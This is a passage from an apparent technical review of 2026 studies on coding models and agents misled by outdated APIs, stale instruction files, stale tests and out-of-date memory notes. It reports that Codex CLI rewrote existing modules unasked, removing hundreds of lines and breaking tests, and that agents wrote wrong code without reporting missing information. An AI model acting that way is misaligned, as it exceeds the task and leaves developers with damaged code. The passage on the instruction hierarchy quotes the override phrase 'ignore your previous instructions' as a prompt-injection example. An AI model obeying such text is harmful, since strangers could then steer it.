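| Invalid | A function that exists in this version but isn't the intended one | `np.sum` |
| Anachronistic | A function that exists only in other versions | `np.trapz`, removed in 2.4 |
| Unknown | A function that exists in none of the versions covered | `np.curve_area` |

Arguments fall into the same classes, except that they have no "invalid" class. In version 2.4, `newshape` would be an anachronistic argument. An argument classed as "unknown" is occasionally correct, because some functions accept arguments that their signatures don't list.

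Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. All of them scored between 5.6 and 12.6 points lower on evolving APIs. The table shows the best model from each developer, with scores averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
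| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

To rank the models, the researchers combine the stable score S and the evolving score E for each library and task:

score = 2SE / (S + E) − ½σ − ½A,

where σ is the standard deviation of E across versions and A is the rate of anachronistic errors on evolving APIs. The first term is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either S or E is low. GPT-5.4 has a harmonic mean of about 89 and a final score of 86.0. GPT-5.5 comes second with 85.1, because its results vary more between versions.

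The gap is widest for recent versions. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 was 7.5 points worse on evolving APIs in the oldest version and 24.8 points worse in the newest. An early training cutoff can't fully explain this, because the gap also grew for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are all later than every version tested. For models with earlier cutoffs, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points across releases after it.

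Cipollone and colleagues think the cause is the amount of code that existed for each version when the models were trained. This is plausible, since programmers have had years to publish code for an old version and perhaps only months for a new one, but the researchers didn't measure it. The evolving group also combines changed signatures with new functions, which can appear only in the later versions. Part of the widening gap may therefore come from functions the models rarely saw, rather than from confusion between versions.

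The types of error support the same conclusion. These are the results for evolving PyTorch APIs, in percent. The rows for choosing a function omit answers with no recognisable call.

| Model and task | Correct | Invalid | Anachronistic | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, choosing a function | 67.8 | 15.1 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.5, choosing a function | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.1, recalling arguments | 61.5 | – | 12.2 | 26.3 |
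| GPT-5.5, recalling arguments | 87.1 | – | 6.3 | 6.5 |

The models almost never used a function from another version, but they fairly often used an argument from one. The paper attributes the loss to confusion between versions rather than invention. Its figures support this less clearly, since GPT-5.1 produced more than twice as many unknown arguments as anachronistic ones.

### Why naming the version had so little effect

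In the API-calling task, giving the models a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Then adding a line with the library's name and exact version brought no further measurable improvement.

The description came from the library's documentation but didn't include the function's name or signature. It gave the model the programmer's goal, so the gain doesn't show that documentation corrects outdated calls.

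The version number could also help in only a few cases. This task had about five stable APIs for every evolving one, and the correct call to a stable API is the same in every version. Even among the evolving APIs, very few errors were anachronistic functions, which a version number should most directly prevent. Arguments leave more room for confusion between versions, but every signature-recall question included the version, so there were no results without it for comparison.

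Still, a model that knew the versions well should have gained something. Models may not have learned which code belongs to which version, because in a typical project the call to `reshape` is in one file and the version number is in another, and code in online answers often has no version number. Training on such text teaches a model P(y|x), the mixture of all versions, much better than P(y|x, v). If 95% of the calls that name the argument use `newshape`, the model will tend to write `newshape` for NumPy 2.4 as well as for 1.26. Similarly, a year in the prompt changed the date that models stated but hardly affected their verb tenses.

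In another experiment, naming the version helped a little. Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, gave three models 316 programming tasks and ran the code with older and newer library versions. They chose 13 libraries with breaking changes, so the version mattered more often than in LibEvoBench. Naming the libraries and versions raised the success rate by 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and lowered it by 0.7 in the other. One point is about three tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

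### Whether tools solve the problem

LibEvoBench's main tests allowed no tools and no step-by-step reasoning, whereas a coding agent can search for documentation, open the installed library and run its code. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent still writes hundreds of calls in a single pass, and looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. A model that hasn't learned that an API has changed will use a familiar one, and if that code runs, nothing prompts the model to check it.

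They tested part of this reply. With reasoning, three models did better on PyTorch, but the gap between stable and evolving APIs still widened at about the same rate. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. They also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 API-calling questions, each of which named the exact version. The model never used it, perhaps because the instructions told it to output only the missing code. It also couldn't run its answer, which would have immediately exposed a call with a removed argument.

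Agents with ordinary tools look things up when they know a library has changed. For *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) collected 203 real upgrades, across five software ecosystems, that also required changes to the project's own code. The agents had an hour for each upgrade and could read documentation and run tests. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the installed library in 74% to 89% of attempts and ran tests or builds in 79% to 95%.

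Even so, the best combination of model and agent software completed only 100 of the 203 upgrades. These were harder than ordinary upgrades because Luo and colleagues kept only cases that had needed human repairs. Stronger models have also come out since. The most common problem, present in 36.5% of failures, was an incomplete repair. In one project, an upgrade changed the type of an identification number from `int` to `int64`. Two agents updated the code that received the number but left another function converting it back to `int`.

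Reading documentation didn't guarantee success. GPT-5.5 completed 100 upgrades with one agent program, where it consulted documentation in 18 attempts, and 99 with another, where it did so in 97. When Luo and colleagues told both agents to consult migration guides, update every affected part of the project and test the result, the number of completed upgrades rose by 15.0% with the first program and 6.1% with the second.

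Agents may underuse a library unless they are prompted to use it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs with a library available, and the agents rewrote features it already provided. A more prescriptive prompt mainly increased GPT-5.6 Luna's use of the library. The study was about reuse rather than outdated calls, and the programs could be written without the library, so rewriting a feature wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the result fits Cipollone and colleagues' argument that access to the right information is not enough if nothing prompts the agent to use it.

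### Documentation or source code

Le-Anh and colleagues also tested which kind of information helps most. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt with the older library versions.

| Information given to the model | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the library | 24.7 | 26.7 | 31.5 |
| Library name and version | 26.5 | 28.6 | 35.3 |
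| Documentation for that version | 25.3 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| Source code of that version | 29.4 | 33.0 | 37.7 |

All three models did best when given source code. In a separate test, a model without access to a library's source wrote the argument `base_url`, but the installed version expected `baseurl`, so the program failed. With the source, the model wrote the call correctly. The comparison somewhat favours source code, because the method that retrieved it also had the model plan its program first. Most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results, and many of these probably had nothing to do with versions.

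Documentation made a larger difference in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 older models on 270 API changes. Of the programs that used the new API, 42.55% ran when the model had only a short description of the change, and 66.36% ran when it also had the full documentation. Asking the model to check its own code against the documentation helped further.

Retrieval and testing also work well together. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program using LangChain, a fast-changing library for building applications on language models. Three of the program's import statements, which load parts of a library, used outdated locations. The researchers then built a system that finds the relevant documentation, writes the code, checks it and corrects any errors it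 finds. On 300 tasks, this reduced library-related errors by 38.1% to 54.6%, depending on the model. Those errors included missing and unused imports as well as version errors.

### Checks before accepting the code

A programmer or coding agent can make these checks in order.

1. Read the pinned version in `requirements.txt` or the project's equivalent file. Then print the installed version, for example with `np.__version__`, in the environment where the code will run. If the two differ, fix that first.

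2. Inspect the installed signature. In Python, `inspect.signature(np.reshape)` lists the arguments that the installed function accepts. For many other NumPy functions this produced an error before version 2.4, in which case `help()` or the source code is the alternative.

3. Give the model documentation for the same version. The signature alone can be misleading, because NumPy 2.1 lists both `shape` and `newshape`, and only the accompanying text marks `newshape` as deprecated. A general web search may not be enough either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that had web search but still failed a task where the right function depended on the version of PyTorch.

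4. Run the code with the pinned version and with warnings switched on (`python -W default`). Test the results as well, since a program can finish without an error and still be wrong. In the coffee-shop program, a test that `_.sample()` returned three items would have pointed straight to the changed call.

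## Coding agents that trust an old description of the code

A project's code can change several times a day, so much of what a coding agent reads about it may be out of date. A search may return a function as it stood before the last commit. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md may contain a command that stopped working months ago, and a test may check behaviour that the developers have since changed. The agent could often discover the difference by opening the current code. In experiments from 2026, some agents didn't check the current code, and others noticed the difference but still followed the old description.

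### Snippets from an earlier commit

One of the 17 function changes in the experiment by Weng and colleagues concerns `_nullpager`, a helper in the Python library Click that writes plain text to a stream. A commit reduced its arguments from three to two. When the researchers supplied only the old version, both language models wrote a call with three arguments. Across the experiment, the two models wrote 28 obsolete calls when given only the old version. Of these, 22 left out an argument that the current version requires, and five kept one that it no longer accepts. In the remaining case, the model rebuilt the old function itself.

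The table shows how many of the 17 calls were obsolete under each of the five conditions.

| Code in the model's input | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 | 0 |
| Old version only | 15 | 13 |
| Neither version | 0 | 0 |
| Current version, then old | 4 | 5 |
| Old version, then current | 4 | 5 |

Given only the current version, Qwen wrote the right call in all 17 cases and gpt-4.1-mini in 15. Given neither version, both models got the same single case right, a call to `Session.get` in the popular library Requests, which both had probably seen in training.

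Adding the current snippet corrected most of the errors, and the order of the two snippets didn't affect the totals. The prompt didn't identify the newer version, so it isn't obvious how the models chose it. They may have preferred the longer argument list, which would usually have been right because the current version takes more arguments than the old one in most of the 17 cases. `_nullpager` is an exception, and Qwen got it wrong in both orders.

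With only 17 cases, the 95% interval for the rate of obsolete calls is 66% to 97% for Qwen and 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini. The researchers had removed two cases that Qwen failed even with the current snippet. Including those two cases, Qwen wrote obsolete calls in 15 of 19. Both models are old, and neither could open the repository or run its code, as a coding agent can.

Newer agents sometimes report that information is missing. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed every value that a set of edits depended on. Claude Code with Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 never reported this and wrote a wrong migration in all eight of its trials. An old snippet gives even a cautious agent no reason to stop, because nothing appears to be missing. Outdated documents similarly turned right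 answers to medical questions into wrong ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats retrieved code as valid only for the repository state that the index captured, and recommends storing an identifier for that state with the index. A commit hash can serve as the identifier only if nobody has edited the files since that commit. An agent halfway through a task has usually changed some code already, so even a snippet from the latest commit may be out of date. An agent's own notes about a codebase also need to be labeled with the repository state they describe.

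### How common outdated instruction files are

Claude Code and Codex CLI load the instruction file at the start of every session, so one outdated line can affect every task. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for such lines in 356 public repositories picked at random from 4,420 with instruction files. They used a checker that Treude had helped build for README files. It extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements from the instruction file, then searches for each name in the code at the commit that first added the file and at the latest commit. A name found at the first commit but not at the latest counts as stale.

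The checker flagged 230 of 18,048 references. The flagged references were in 82 repositories, 23.0% of the sample. For example, one AGENTS.md file named a conversion script that no longer existed.

One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms (often ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code) and six were unclear. At least half of the 82 repositories had only one flagged reference. If 36% of those flags were wrong, which counts the unclear cases as errors, about 15 repositories would drop out and the share would fall from 23.0% to 19% or less. But the checker also misses many problems, including names that developers added in later edits of the file. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as evidence that existing tools can find stale references, not as a precise estimate of how common they are.

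A search for missing names can't find an outdated convention. For example, if a team switches from `print` to Python's logging module, the search won't flag the line "Use print() for progress messages", because `print` still exists.

### When an outdated convention meets current code

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed another. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of choice, such as `print` versus logging. Each kind appeared in both directions, so a model's bias toward one convention could not favour either the code or the file overall. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project.

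In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file included an extra one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to list every conflict in the final reply. This file applies to all of the user's projects.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
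| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

For both agents together, 90.1% of choices followed the file without the sentence, and 91.4% followed the code with it.

Claude Code made mistakes even when it had read the code. In one final reply, it listed four modules that still used logging and other conventions, and concluded that the code was at fault for not following CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI sometimes went further and changed the code. In 20 runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Neither agent rewrote anything when the sentence was included.

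Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 of their trials, even when following it made the code worse. For example, agents used floating-point numbers for money, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents. In a further experiment, agents chose the better of two forms 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a wrong one.

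Deleting a wrong convention is therefore better than leaving it in place, but correcting it helps far more. The 33% also shows that agents often fail to pick up a convention from code even when nothing contradicts it. Xu and Wu never ran their projects without an instruction file, so their results don't show how often the agents would have departed from the code without one.

### Why an instruction outweighs the code

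Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code places the text of CLAUDE.md in a message before the user's task, under a heading with an instruction to follow it exactly. Codex CLI delivers AGENTS.md in a similar message with a plainer heading. The existing code arrives later, as output from a file-reading tool, and developers train models to give such output less authority.

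The reason for this training is security. A web page or a file may contain hidden text such as "ignore your previous instructions", and a model that obeyed it would let strangers control the agent. Wallace and colleagues proposed a ranking of sources in 2024, known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as

system > developer > user > tool.

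They define it with sets of acceptable responses. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses allowed by the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

A lower-ranked instruction applies only if a response can satisfy both it and every higher-ranked instruction. Suppose a user-level message requires `print` and a comment in a source file says to use only logging. No code can satisfy both, so the comment has no effect. Dates don't matter, so an old higher-level instruction overrides a newer lower-level one when they conflict.

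However, the rule covers conflicts between instructions, and a module that merely uses logging isn't an instruction. Xu and Wu's explanation therefore works only if the training also makes models give less weight to facts they read through tools. Their results fit this account, since the agents followed the file even after noticing the conflict, and one added instruction reversed the outcome. The ranking alone can't explain that reversal, because the added instruction and the stale line arrive in the same message. Xu and Wu argue that the added instruction prevails because it deals with exactly this kind of conflict.

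Another explanation fits the results about as well. A written convention that contradicts the code may record a decision the team hasn't carried out yet, in which case new code should follow the file. Claude Code's complaint about modules that "still" use logging suggests this reading. Moving the same rule into a document that the agent opens with a tool could separate the explanations. Neither study did this, and Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the authority of a source, its form or the order of reading is decisive. The ranking also doesn't explain why Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration.

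This ambiguity limits the one-sentence fix, because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team writes a new convention into CLAUDE.md before changing the code, the sentence will make agents continue with the old one. Asking for a list of disagreements reduces the risk, since someone on the team can then correct whichever source is wrong. Both agents supplied a list in all 160 runs with the sentence. Xu and Wu suggest that model developers train models to distinguish rules to follow, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions that a model can check against the code, such as "We use print for progress messages".

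### Outdated paths and commands

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* describes outdated lines with much milder effects. Tural Mehtiyev and colleagues took three lines from active projects: a test command, a set of steps for adding a component, and the location of a file. Each was correct until a commit moved the code. They planted 22 small bugs and had Claude Code, running Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, fix them with the line left outdated, corrected or deleted. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

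| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the version of the line made no detectable difference to their success.

Whether an agent used an outdated line of the description depended mainly on the task. Every fix ends with running the tests, so nearly every run included the old command. No task required the file whose listed location was wrong. The outdated steps for adding a component had the most effect when the bug report was vague. Agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report named only a general area of the code, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

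Only the outdated test command measurably added work. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check after the fix ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't flag an error. With the command deleted, Sonnet still made 7.8 calls per run, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

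In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent reached the right place, typically within two more calls. But only 21 of the final replies mentioned the outdated line, and none proposed correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The prompts asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was reasonable, but the next session would start with the same wrong line.

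These results look very different from Xu and Wu's, although both studies tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. The agents were no more sceptical of old commands than of old conventions, since 78 of 80 runs used the outdated test command. The results differ because only the old command gives the agent a sign of a problem. Code that calls `print` still runs after a team has switched to logging, so the old convention stays in the finished code. A command that refers to a missing folder fails, and the agent eventually sees the error message, searches for the new location and finishes with correct code.

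The studies also measured different things. Xu and Wu designed every feature so that the agent had to make choices on which the file and the code disagreed, and scored those choices. Mehtiyev and colleagues scored whether the agent had fixed a bug, which it could often do without the outdated line.

### Tests that still pass

A test also describes the code, because it records what the test's writer expected the code to do at the time. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects a code change can have on tests. A breaking test fails after the change. A stale test still passes but no longer checks the intended behaviour properly. A missing test is one that developers need to write for new behaviour.

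One commit to jsoup, a Java library for working with HTML, had all three effects. It changed the library's output so that certain elements start on a new, indented line. Several tests failed because they checked for the old layout. The test `unwrap()` still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it couldn't detect the change. The developer rewrote that test to compare the formatted output and added another for the new layout.

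Shang and colleagues built the TEBench benchmark from 314 such commits in ten Java projects. An agent receives the new code with the old tests and must find and update the tests that need attention. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's changes that match the developer's) and recall (the share of the developer's changes that the agent also made). The average F1 across seven combinations of agent and model was 59.9% for breaking tests, 52.9% for missing tests and 35.8% for stale tests.

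The researchers call the agents' usual method an "execute-fail-fix" loop. The agent runs the tests, repairs those that fail, and stops when they all pass and cover enough of the changed code. Stale tests never fail, so an agent following this loop has no reason to look at them. On the jsoup commit, the three agents the researchers examined in detail repaired every breaking test, but none edited `unwrap()`.

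A simple program that lists every test calling the changed code found 59.1% of the stale tests, while the agents found 42.2% on average. But fewer than 2% of the tests it listed were ones the developer had changed because they were stale, so someone still has to judge what each test is supposed to check. Once an agent has found a stale test, repairing it is often easy. On commits with only stale tests, the agents' average F1 was 33.1%, but their updates scored 78.4% for quality.

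The low F1 for stale tests may partly reflect how TEBench defines them. It counts a passing test as stale if the developer edited it in the same commit, but developers also edit tests to fix typos or cover more cases. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) excludes such tests for this reason. Shang and colleagues removed commits whose test changes affected neither the results nor the coverage, but the remaining commits can still contain incidental edits that no agent could predict. The models they tested were also older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

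TEBench tells the agents that the code is current and forbids them to change it, so they don't have to decide whether a failing test or the code is wrong. In ordinary work, an agent usually has to make that decision. If it trusts an outdated test, it may restore the code's old behaviour, much as an old bug report led a small model to undo a correct repair.

### What an evaluation has to record

Evaluations of coding agents usually run tests on the finished code and report the share of tasks that pass. Two runs that end with identical files must get the same score, however good the tests are. In four of the eight test-command tasks in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Sonnet produced exactly the same patch in all 15 runs, whether the line in the instruction file was outdated, corrected or deleted. An evaluation could detect the extra work in those tasks only by recording what the agent did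 during the run.

When finished code follows an outdated convention, the tests may not catch it. Without the extra sentence, 143 of Xu and Wu's 160 runs passed all their tests, although most choices followed the wrong convention. If the tests themselves are out of date, passing them is weak evidence that the new behaviour is right.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The commit that each snippet or instruction describes | Whether the agent received outdated information |
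| Every use of a path, command or function that no longer exists | Whether the agent acted on that information |
| How many tests each test command ran | Checks that appeared to succeed but tested nothing |
| Tool calls, tokens and time | Extra work |
| The conventions in the new code, and edits to unrelated code | Damage that the tests don't cover |
| The results of new tests on the old code | Tests that don't capture the change |
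| The final reply, and the instruction file after the run | Whether the problem will recur |

Running new tests on the old code is particularly useful because it shows whether they can detect the change. Wang and colleagues asked agents with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for a change, and required each test to pass on the new code and fail on the old. Between 17% and 20% of the agents' tests passed on both. The researchers also introduced small deliberate faults into the code. Tests that the agents had updated detected about 45% of these faults, while the developers' own tests detected 46% to 48%. Scores of this kind need a human baseline, since 45% looks poor on its own.

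A list of the files an agent opened doesn't show which information it used. Claude Code could describe the conflicting code in detail and still follow the old description. Agents can also rely on what they learned in training, which the list doesn't capture. Mohammadi and colleagues built a score from the related files that an agent had read shortly before each edit. On tasks from well-known public repositories, the score predicted success no better than chance.

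To measure how much extra work an outdated line causes, an evaluator should compare runs of the same agent on the same task with the line outdated, corrected and deleted. A looser comparison won't work because agents vary too much in how much work they do. In one set of runs by Mohammadi and colleagues, every configuration passed every test, but input tokens ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million. Differences that large would hide the effect of two extra tool calls.

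The total number of extra tool calls also depends on how often sessions use the outdated line. If a team runs n sessions, a share q of them use the line, and each use adds c tool calls, the line adds n × q × c calls. For Sonnet and the outdated test command, c was about two. If a team ran 200 sessions a month and 90% of them used the command, its agents would make about 360 extra calls a month until someone edited that line.

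Mehtiyev and colleagues estimated c but not q, which depends on the tasks a team gives its agents. Each run also started from a fresh copy of the repository, as benchmark runs usually do, so the outdated line was back every time. Researchers could measure the accumulated harm directly by giving an agent a series of ordinary tasks in one repository, keeping its changes between tasks, and recording how many tasks pass before it corrects the line or reports it to someone who can.

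## Keeping an agent's memory of a codebase valid

A coding agent that starts each session with no record of earlier ones can't carry over an old mistake, but it has to work out the same things again. An agent that keeps notes avoids that work but may act on a note that is out of date. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an old record can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired. The survey also found that researchers had worked more on storing and retrieving information than on revising or withdrawing it.

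Notes can save a lot of work while the code stays the same. In *STRATUM*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) took eight real bugs from two Python libraries, Flask and Requests. A Claude Sonnet agent investigated each bug and wrote notes on its cause and the approaches that had failed. In a new session, a smaller model, Claude Haiku, got a description of the same symptoms and had to name the file at fault. The table gives the length of Haiku's input in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

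| What Haiku had | Right file named | Median input |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the repository | 6 of 24 trials | 197,000 tokens |
| Search, and the notes on that bug | 21 of 24 | 43,000 |
| Search, and the notes on all eight bugs | 8 of 8 | 42,000 |
| The whole repository in its input | 14 of 16 | 164,000 per call |

This is close to a best case for notes, because Sonnet had already solved the same eight bugs and nobody changed the code between sessions. Sehgal and colleagues didn't measure what it would take to keep the notes current as files change. Reading the whole repository worked equally well and requires no notes that could go out of date, but it is possible only for small projects. The web framework Django, for example, is 31 times too large for Haiku's input.

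### Commit history as memory

A repository already contains one record of past work, its commit history. An entry in that history doesn't go stale as a note does, because it describes a change that someone made on a certain date. It also contains information that is hard to find in the current code. In 852 commits from four Python projects, Sehgal and colleagues looked at every pair of files that changed together. For 47.3% of the pairs, they found no link through imports or the names of tests. (They took the imports from the latest version of each project, so some older links may be missing.)

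Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, turned this history into a memory for LocAgent, an agent that finds the code responsible for a reported problem. LocAgent normally searches a map of the project's files, functions and imports. The researchers added two kinds of memory:

- Past commits. The agent can search the messages of the 7,000 commits before the problem by keyword, then open a commit to see the changes and any linked bug report.
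- File summaries. A language model writes a short description of each of the 200 files that developers edited most often in those commits, and the agent can search the descriptions.

One Django bug shows how this can help. Django generated a program with a missing import statement, and LocAgent stopped searching before it found the code that writes those statements. A keyword search for "migration" and "import" brings up several earlier fixes in the same part of Django, and the summary of the faulty file describes the file as handling import statements.

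The table shows how often the agent's five best guesses included every file that the real fix changed.

| Memory | SWE-bench-verified (500 problems, 12 projects) | SWE-bench-live (130 problems, 62 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 63.1% |
| Past commits | 74.3% | 64.6% |
| File summaries | 72.8% | 63.9% |
| Both | 76.5% | 66.2% |

The gain on SWE-bench-live is only four problems, which could easily be chance. On the larger benchmark, better guesses also led to more repairs, raising the share of problems solved from 37.0% to 40.4%. All of these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a stronger agent might gain less because it would find more of the files without help.

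In projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, memory lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 54.3%, a loss of six problems out of 46. Wang and colleagues think the short histories contained little of use and distracted the agent. Memory also raised the average cost per problem, most on problems that LocAgent had failed without it.

Unlike the commits, the file summaries can become outdated, because each describes a file as it stood when the model read it. The method summarizes the files that developers edit most often, which are probably the next to change. The paper treats building the memory as a one-time cost, about $46 for 200 summaries, but a team would have to pay part of that again whenever those files changed. The experiment doesn't show how much an old summary hurts. The tool that displays old commits also carries a warning that their line numbers may not match the current code.

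### What a claim was checked against

Suppose an agent checks a price calculation and leaves the note "VIP price is correct, see `rates.py`". A month later, `rates.py` has changed. The note doesn't record what the first agent saw in the file, so the next agent can't tell whether the change matters.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) proposes storing each claim with a digest of the exact content that the agent checked it against. A digest is a short code computed from the content. It stays the same as long as the content does, and almost certainly changes if the content changes.

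In their example, a team maintains a port of a reference program, meaning a copy of it in another language. The team receives each update of the reference as a folder of files, with no commit history. The reference's `rates.py` contains a table with a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and an agent has confirmed that the port calculates both prices correctly. The method then works as follows.

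1. Identify the exact value. The price calculation doesn't use the table's own name. It uses the names `BASE_RATE` and `ACTIVE_RATE`, which other code connects to the table. The software follows them to the entries `RATE_TABLE["base"]` and `RATE_TABLE["vip"]`. If it stopped at the names, it would miss a change in the table.

2. Store a digest of it. The claim about the base price gets a digest of 0.10, and the claim about the VIP price gets a digest of 0.80.

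3. Compare after an update. When a new version of the reference arrives, the software computes the digests of both entries again.

4. Mark the claim. The base rate is still 0.10, so the claim about the base price is unaffected. The supplier has left the new VIP rate out of the update, so nobody can check the VIP price, and that claim is unprovable. If the update had included a VIP rate of 0.75, the claim would be affected, and the agent could check the port against the new rate.

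| Result of the comparison | Status of the claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every digest matches | Unaffected | Keep using the claim |
| A digest differs, and the new content is available | Affected | Check the claim again |
| Changed content is unavailable | Unprovable | Withdraw the claim and report what is missing |

An agent can keep the code that a withdrawn claim describes. The port keeps its VIP rate of 0.80, the last value anyone verified, because an invented rate could be wrong and an empty one would break a working program.

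A comparison of whole files would have flagged both prices, since both rates are in `rates.py`. But a precise comparison has a weakness of its own. It can detect changes only in the content that someone thought to record. If the calculation also reads a rounding rule that nobody recorded, a change to that rule will leave the claim marked as unaffected. For a behaviour v, the record is complete only if

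reads(v) ⊆ recorded(v),

where reads(v) is everything the code for v reads, and a recorded table counts as covering all its entries. Software can work out reads(v) from the code and compare it with the record. In the experiments, one agent made such a comparison without being told to and found a shared helper function that was missing from every earlier record.

### Results on generated repositories

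Hsu and colleagues tested the method on seven generated projects. Each had 96 behaviours, small calculations like the price example, spread over 12 modules. An update changed about 18 values, swapped two steps in one calculation, and withheld three definitions. The agent could read the reference but not run it, and had to label each behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

Checking by whole file flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours, but only about 17 were affected or unprovable, so about four in five flags were false alarms.

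Each agent had notes with digests, ordinary prose notes, or no notes. The prose notes were complete and correct, and each line recorded where an earlier agent had checked one behaviour. The score is F1 for finding the behaviours that were no longer safe to rely on. An agent that flagged all 88 behaviours would score about 0.32.

| Median F1 over seven projects | Notes with digests | Prose notes | No notes |
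|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With Haiku, the notes with digests performed better in all seven projects. If digests made no difference, the chance of all seven results going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. Prose notes were no better than none, even though every line in them had been true before the update.

The comparison for Sonnet was inconclusive. Sonnet scored perfectly with digests in every project, but it also scored perfectly with prose notes in three projects and with no notes in four. Digests therefore beat prose notes in four projects and no notes in three. The corresponding probabilities are 12.5% and 25%, too high to rule out chance. Sonnet often managed without notes by comparing the update with the port's own data, which still contained the old values. Two of its lower scores occurred because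 the agents found leftover compiled files from an earlier version of the reference, and so also flagged changes from before the last check.

A correct comparison doesn't guarantee a correct report. In Haiku's one poor result with digests, the software listed all 18 behaviours that needed attention, but the agent decided most were fine and reported only four. In another project, Haiku labelled everything correctly but then damaged the port, which cut the number of passing tests from 520 to 0.

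The researchers generated the projects because no real project has a complete list of which behaviours depend on which values. The generated projects were easier in some ways than real work, since the values were plain data and every indirect name led to a single definition. The researchers ran each combination once and didn't measure its cost.

They also removed the commit history, because agents could have found the answer in it. In an early round that included the history, 19 of 24 agents compared the update with the previous commit, and the type of notes made no difference. In an ordinary repository, a note with a commit hash may therefore be nearly as useful as one with digests, because `git diff` shows everything that has changed since that commit. Digests are most useful for material that arrives without a history, such as a supplier's software kit or generated code.

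### Changes that no message states

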